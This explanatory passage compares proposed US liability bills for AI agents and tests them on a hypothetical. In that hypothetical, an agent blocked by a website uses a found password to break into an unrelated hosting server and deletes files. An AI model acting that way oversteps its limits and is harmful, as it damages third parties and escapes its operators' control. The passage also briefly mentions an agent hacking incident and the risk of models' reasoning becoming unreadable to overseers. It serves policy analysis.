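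A contract between two companies doesn't limit the rights of people who never agreed to it. Rui could claim full compensation from the agent's manufacturer regardless of its contract with the model's developer. The contract would determine only which company bears the cost in the end. If the manufacturer is bankrupt and the developer's model was defective, Rui can still claim from the developer.

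## Which liability rules are US lawmakers proposing, and what would they change?

Rui can claim against a model's developer because the European Union rewrote its product liability law to include software. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and politicians disagree about whether it should.

### The White House prefers existing law

Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and David Sacks, who used to be the White House's AI czar, would rather rely on the liability law that already exists than write new rules. In September 2026, Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game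 for Models Gone Rogue*).

One argument for this position is that courts can examine harm that has already happened, whereas regulators have to predict it. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. But current law doesn't reliably produce the result Bessent described. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Few court decisions help answer either question.

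Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who wants strict liability for frontier AI, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable. He is most clearly right about the federal hacking law, which requires intent, but a negligence suit could still succeed against a careless company.

LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a similar gap when criminals misuse a model. A court may decide that the criminal's deliberate act ended the developer's responsibility, even if the developer secured the model poorly. The victim could then sue only the criminal, who may have no money. A "light-touch" federal framework summarized by The Fulcrum opposes holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, so it would leave this gap open. That position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's view that creators should be liable for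 what they build.

On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, Trump's new AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. Nine days earlier, a law professor had told the Senate that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or a hostile power exploits them.

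### The Senate hearing of September 30

The professor was Paul Ohm of Georgetown University, one of five witnesses before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Hawley wanted legal duties instead. He argued that agents are products, and that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital's emergency room, the company should be responsible.

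Ohm partly agreed with the White House. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases, and he praised the common law for adapting to new situations. But he thought the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, and he wanted Congress to add to existing law. As LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack, and recommended strict liability for both when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious injury or death.

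Other witnesses focused more on finding out what agents do. Chris Painter, METR's president, called for more public disclosure of models' capabilities and of incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, wanted developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked Congress to require that models' written reasoning stay readable and that independent researchers get employee-level access. He warned that within 12 months models could develop a language that people can't understand. A log of an agent's reasoning would then be of little use to someone trying to prove a case.

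The senators disagreed more about regulation than about whether agents are dangerous. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasized competition with China, while Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments weren't enough.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley had already introduced a liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. It would treat AI systems as products. Hawley compares them to a defective toy car: if it injures a child, the parents can sue the manufacturer (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).

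The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* gives victims four kinds of claim against a developer:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in giving instructions or warnings.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- It sold or distributed a system with a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous.

Under the bill, liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect is strict. For careless design, the victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill doesn't define that term.

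Two other provisions are especially suited to agents. A court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and didn't come solely from something else. A victim then wouldn't have to find the faulty step in a long log, a task at which AI models often fail. The bill also defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer couldn't avoid liability by saying that it never meant its model to learn hacking.

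The bill counts financial loss as harm, which ordinary product liability doesn't, so Dana could sue over her $1,500. The bill also makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability under the Act. Dana could therefore challenge Tessel's $100 limit, and Tessel could challenge the cap in its contract with Norvane.

Deployers have more protection than developers. They become liable as developers only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Otherwise, a court must dismiss the case against them on request, provided that the developer is in the case and able to pay. If the developer is bankrupt or outside US courts' jurisdiction, the deployer is liable in its place. The deployer can then claim the money back from the developer, but it is unlikely to recover much if the developer is bankrupt.

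### The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act

Hawley's newer proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. Introduced with Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that an agent's operator or developer could face civil and criminal liability for hacking.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US senator's bill on liability for AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Senator Murphy says executives could go to prison.

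Roll Call instead describes the standard for developers as "reckless design". Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so a company that merely should have known about a risk may have been careless but not reckless. A "should have known" standard would make more developers liable, but it is an unusually low threshold for sending someone to prison.

A week after the hearing, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The act is a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

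| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Developers and operators of agents | Developers |
| Harm covered | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, some mental distress | Damage and loss from hacking | Harm that agents cause |
| Standard | Reasonable care; strict for unreasonably dangerous defects | Developers: reasonable safeguards if they knew or should have known the agent could hack. Operators: knowledge that it would recklessly cause damage | Strict |
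| Who may bring a case | US and state attorneys general, individuals, groups of individuals | US and state attorneys general; civil liability as well | Those harmed, including third parties |
| Main defenses | No defect or carelessness; a substantial modification alone caused the harm; more than four years have passed | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know the agent could hack | The agent didn't cause the harm; reasonable care is no defense |
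| Stage | Introduced in September 2025 | Announced around October 1, 2026 | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). Reports differ on whether the Hawley-Murphy bill had been introduced. On October 1, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that it had, but LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators were still planning to introduce it.

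Other bills on agents, such as Warner's AI AGENT Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are mainly about access, security and emergency shutdowns.

### One break-in under the three bills

Suppose Tessel writes its own agent software and rents only the model from Norvane. Tessel tells the agent to collect photos of hotels. When one website blocks it, the agent finds an old password in a public file and uses it to enter a server at Brill Hosting, a small company that neither Tessel nor Norvane has dealt with. The agent deletes files while copying the photos. Brill spends $40,000 restoring its systems, and Lena, an illustrator whose website was on the server, loses $6,000 in commissions.

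Nobody told the agent to break in. Norvane's tests had shown that the model could do such things, but Norvane had no safeguard to stop the model from using passwords it found. Tessel did not know about the problem.

Under the AI LEAD Act, Lena could sue Norvane for careless design and argue that including the missing safeguard was a reasonable alternative. Brill's position is weaker because the bill's provision on who can sue mentions individuals but not companies, and the bill lets attorneys general recover damages "on behalf of individuals". However, the bill's definition of a claimant includes corporations, and its heading on developers' liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer". A court might therefore let Brill sue, but Brill may have to rely on state law.

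Tessel might not get the bill's protection for deployers, because it coded the agent and the bill's definition of "developer" includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system. Lena could also argue that Tessel was careless to give the agent access to the open internet without limiting which servers it could enter. The protection would be more useful to a business that rents a finished agent and uses it as intended.

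The Hawley-Murphy bill would make Norvane liable, because Norvane knew about the hacking ability and had no reasonable safeguard. Prosecutors could also bring charges. Tessel, the operator, would probably not be liable, since it had no idea what the agent would do. That would change if its staff had seen the agent use a stolen password the week before and left it running.

The existing hacking law lets a company or an individual sue a violator, but usually only if losses reach $5,000 within a year. Both Brill and Lena meet that threshold. But the law also bars suits over negligent software design, so Brill and Lena could use it against a careless developer only if the new Act overrides that bar.

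The CLAIM Act would make Norvane pay whether or not it had been careful. The bills differ more clearly if one fact changes.

| Norvane's situation | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| It omitted a reasonable safeguard | Norvane pays Lena; Brill's claim is uncertain | Norvane is liable and may face charges | Norvane pays |
| It took every reasonable precaution | Norvane pays only if a defect made the model unreasonably dangerous | Norvane isn't liable | Norvane pays |
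| It was careless and is now bankrupt | Tessel can be liable in its place | Tessel is liable only if it knew of the danger | Norvane owes the money but can't pay |

The proposals differ mainly on whether developers should pay for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. This matters a great deal for agents, because even a careful developer's agents will sometimes fail. The Hawley-Murphy bill would leave victims to bear the cost of those failures, while the CLAIM Act would make the developer pay.

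The bills would apply differently to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both developer and operator. OpenAI was deliberately testing its models' hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing about them, and a case under the Hawley-Murphy bill would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The AI LEAD Act is a poor fit for the attack because its design and strict liability claims both refer to the time when the developer sold or distributed the system, and one of the two models was unreleased.

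The AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before its passage if the victim sued afterwards. This would help victims recover past losses, but it couldn't change how careful anyone had been. The Constitution, however, forbids Congress from backdating the criminal penalties in the Hawley-Murphy bill.

### Small companies and open models

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The sponsors reply in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary that companies could keep innovating and would only have to answer for their choices. This reply is fairly convincing where the standard is reasonable care, since a developer can avoid liability by taking such care. It is less convincing for strict liability, because a developer may have to pay for a defect it could not have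 prevented.

The AI LEAD Act doesn't exempt small companies, and its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include simple statistical software, so a two-person company with a price-prediction tool would face the same rules as OpenAI. Large developers can spread the cost of lawsuits over millions of customers, while a single lawsuit could put a small developer out of business. A size threshold would protect small developers but leave the people they harm with less recourse. The Act's ban on unfair contract terms would help small businesses, because large developers couldn't use contracts to shift all the risk onto them.

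Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't fix or recall the copies. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Open-weight developers usually authorize changes in advance, and they know that some people will remove the safeguards. The exception might therefore protect developers of closed models better than open-weight developers, who need it most.

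The rule that holds deployers liable in place of absent developers could also discourage the use of foreign open models. If Tessel built its agent on a free model from a company that no US court could reach, Tessel could owe as much as if it had made the model. To limit this problem, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint a US representative who can receive lawsuits. But a developer with no US business may not appoint one, and its model would still be available for download.

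More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say improve defense and transparency. None of the three liability bills would ban them. The case for holding developers of these models liable is that they decide what to release and can test it first. LawAI argues that responsibility should fall on those best able to protect and compensate victims. That would apply much more to a rich company that releases an open model than to a student who does.

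### Could victims recover twice?

The AI LEAD Act leaves most state law in place, so Lena could sue Norvane under both the Act and state law. A state attorney general could also seek compensation on behalf of everyone affected. If the attorney general won $6,000 for Lena and she won another $6,000 herself, Norvane would pay for the same loss twice.

US courts don't normally allow this, and would deduct what she had already received. The bill has no rule for this deduction, so Norvane would have to raise the issue in each case. Civil penalties, which the US attorney general could also seek under the bill, are separate because they punish the company and don't compensate Lena. A simple clause on deductions would solve most of the problem without weakening anyone's claim.

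The overlap also creates uncertainty for companies. According to its findings, the bill would make results more predictable, but it would replace state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections. A company operating nationwide could still face 50 different sets of rules. Supporters of a federal minimum would answer that victims in every state would at least have the same basic claims.

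### Attempts to override state law

Some proposals would instead stop states from making their own rules. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also have set national rules on risk plans, incident reports and audits for large frontier developers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass the House.

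By September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override covered only laws written specifically for AI, it could displace California's AB 316, which stops companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense, but Lena could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. If it covered all state liability for AI, she would have only whatever claims Congress gave her.

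The Trump America AI Act, a draft bill from March, would impose a duty of care on AI developers and deployers and override some state AI rules. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that states could still give people greater protection, and that a general clause may preserve much of their ordinary law.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed a more direct limit on liability. Her bill would shield developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products, and it would override state liability rules in that area. According to PYMNTS, a developer would qualify only if it published key information about the system's design. The idea is that a professional who knows a tool's limits can judge when to rely on it. This reasoning applies less well to an agent that acts before the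 professional has seen what it will do.

States may also go further than Congress. In July, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis (2026)) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, treating frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, much as Weil proposes. The second bill would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, and would rule out the defense that an AI model "acted on its own" (Future of Life Institute (2026)). Neither bill has force until a state enacts it, and a federal override could prevent that.

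### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. If the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill don't pass before then, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The AI LEAD Act would also need a new lead sponsor, because Durbin is retiring.

The new majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes. This helps Trahan most, because her party will run the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where she sits. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship but may become more useful to Democrats as a Republican willing to vote for liability. Under the Senate's usual rules, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so Democrats are unlikely to pass a liability bill alone.

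Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted this obstacle in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, though it judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the election. White House officials who say that creators should be liable may find it awkward to oppose a bill that makes them liable, although they could answer that the courts can do this without Congress.

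Democrats don't need Trump's signature to hold hearings or issue subpoenas, and the law firm WilmerHale expects both in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. These could bring out company records that victims would struggle to get. The new majority can also refuse to pass a bill overriding state law. If Congress and Trump can't agree on liability, claims like Lena's will still depend mostly on state courts and legislatures.
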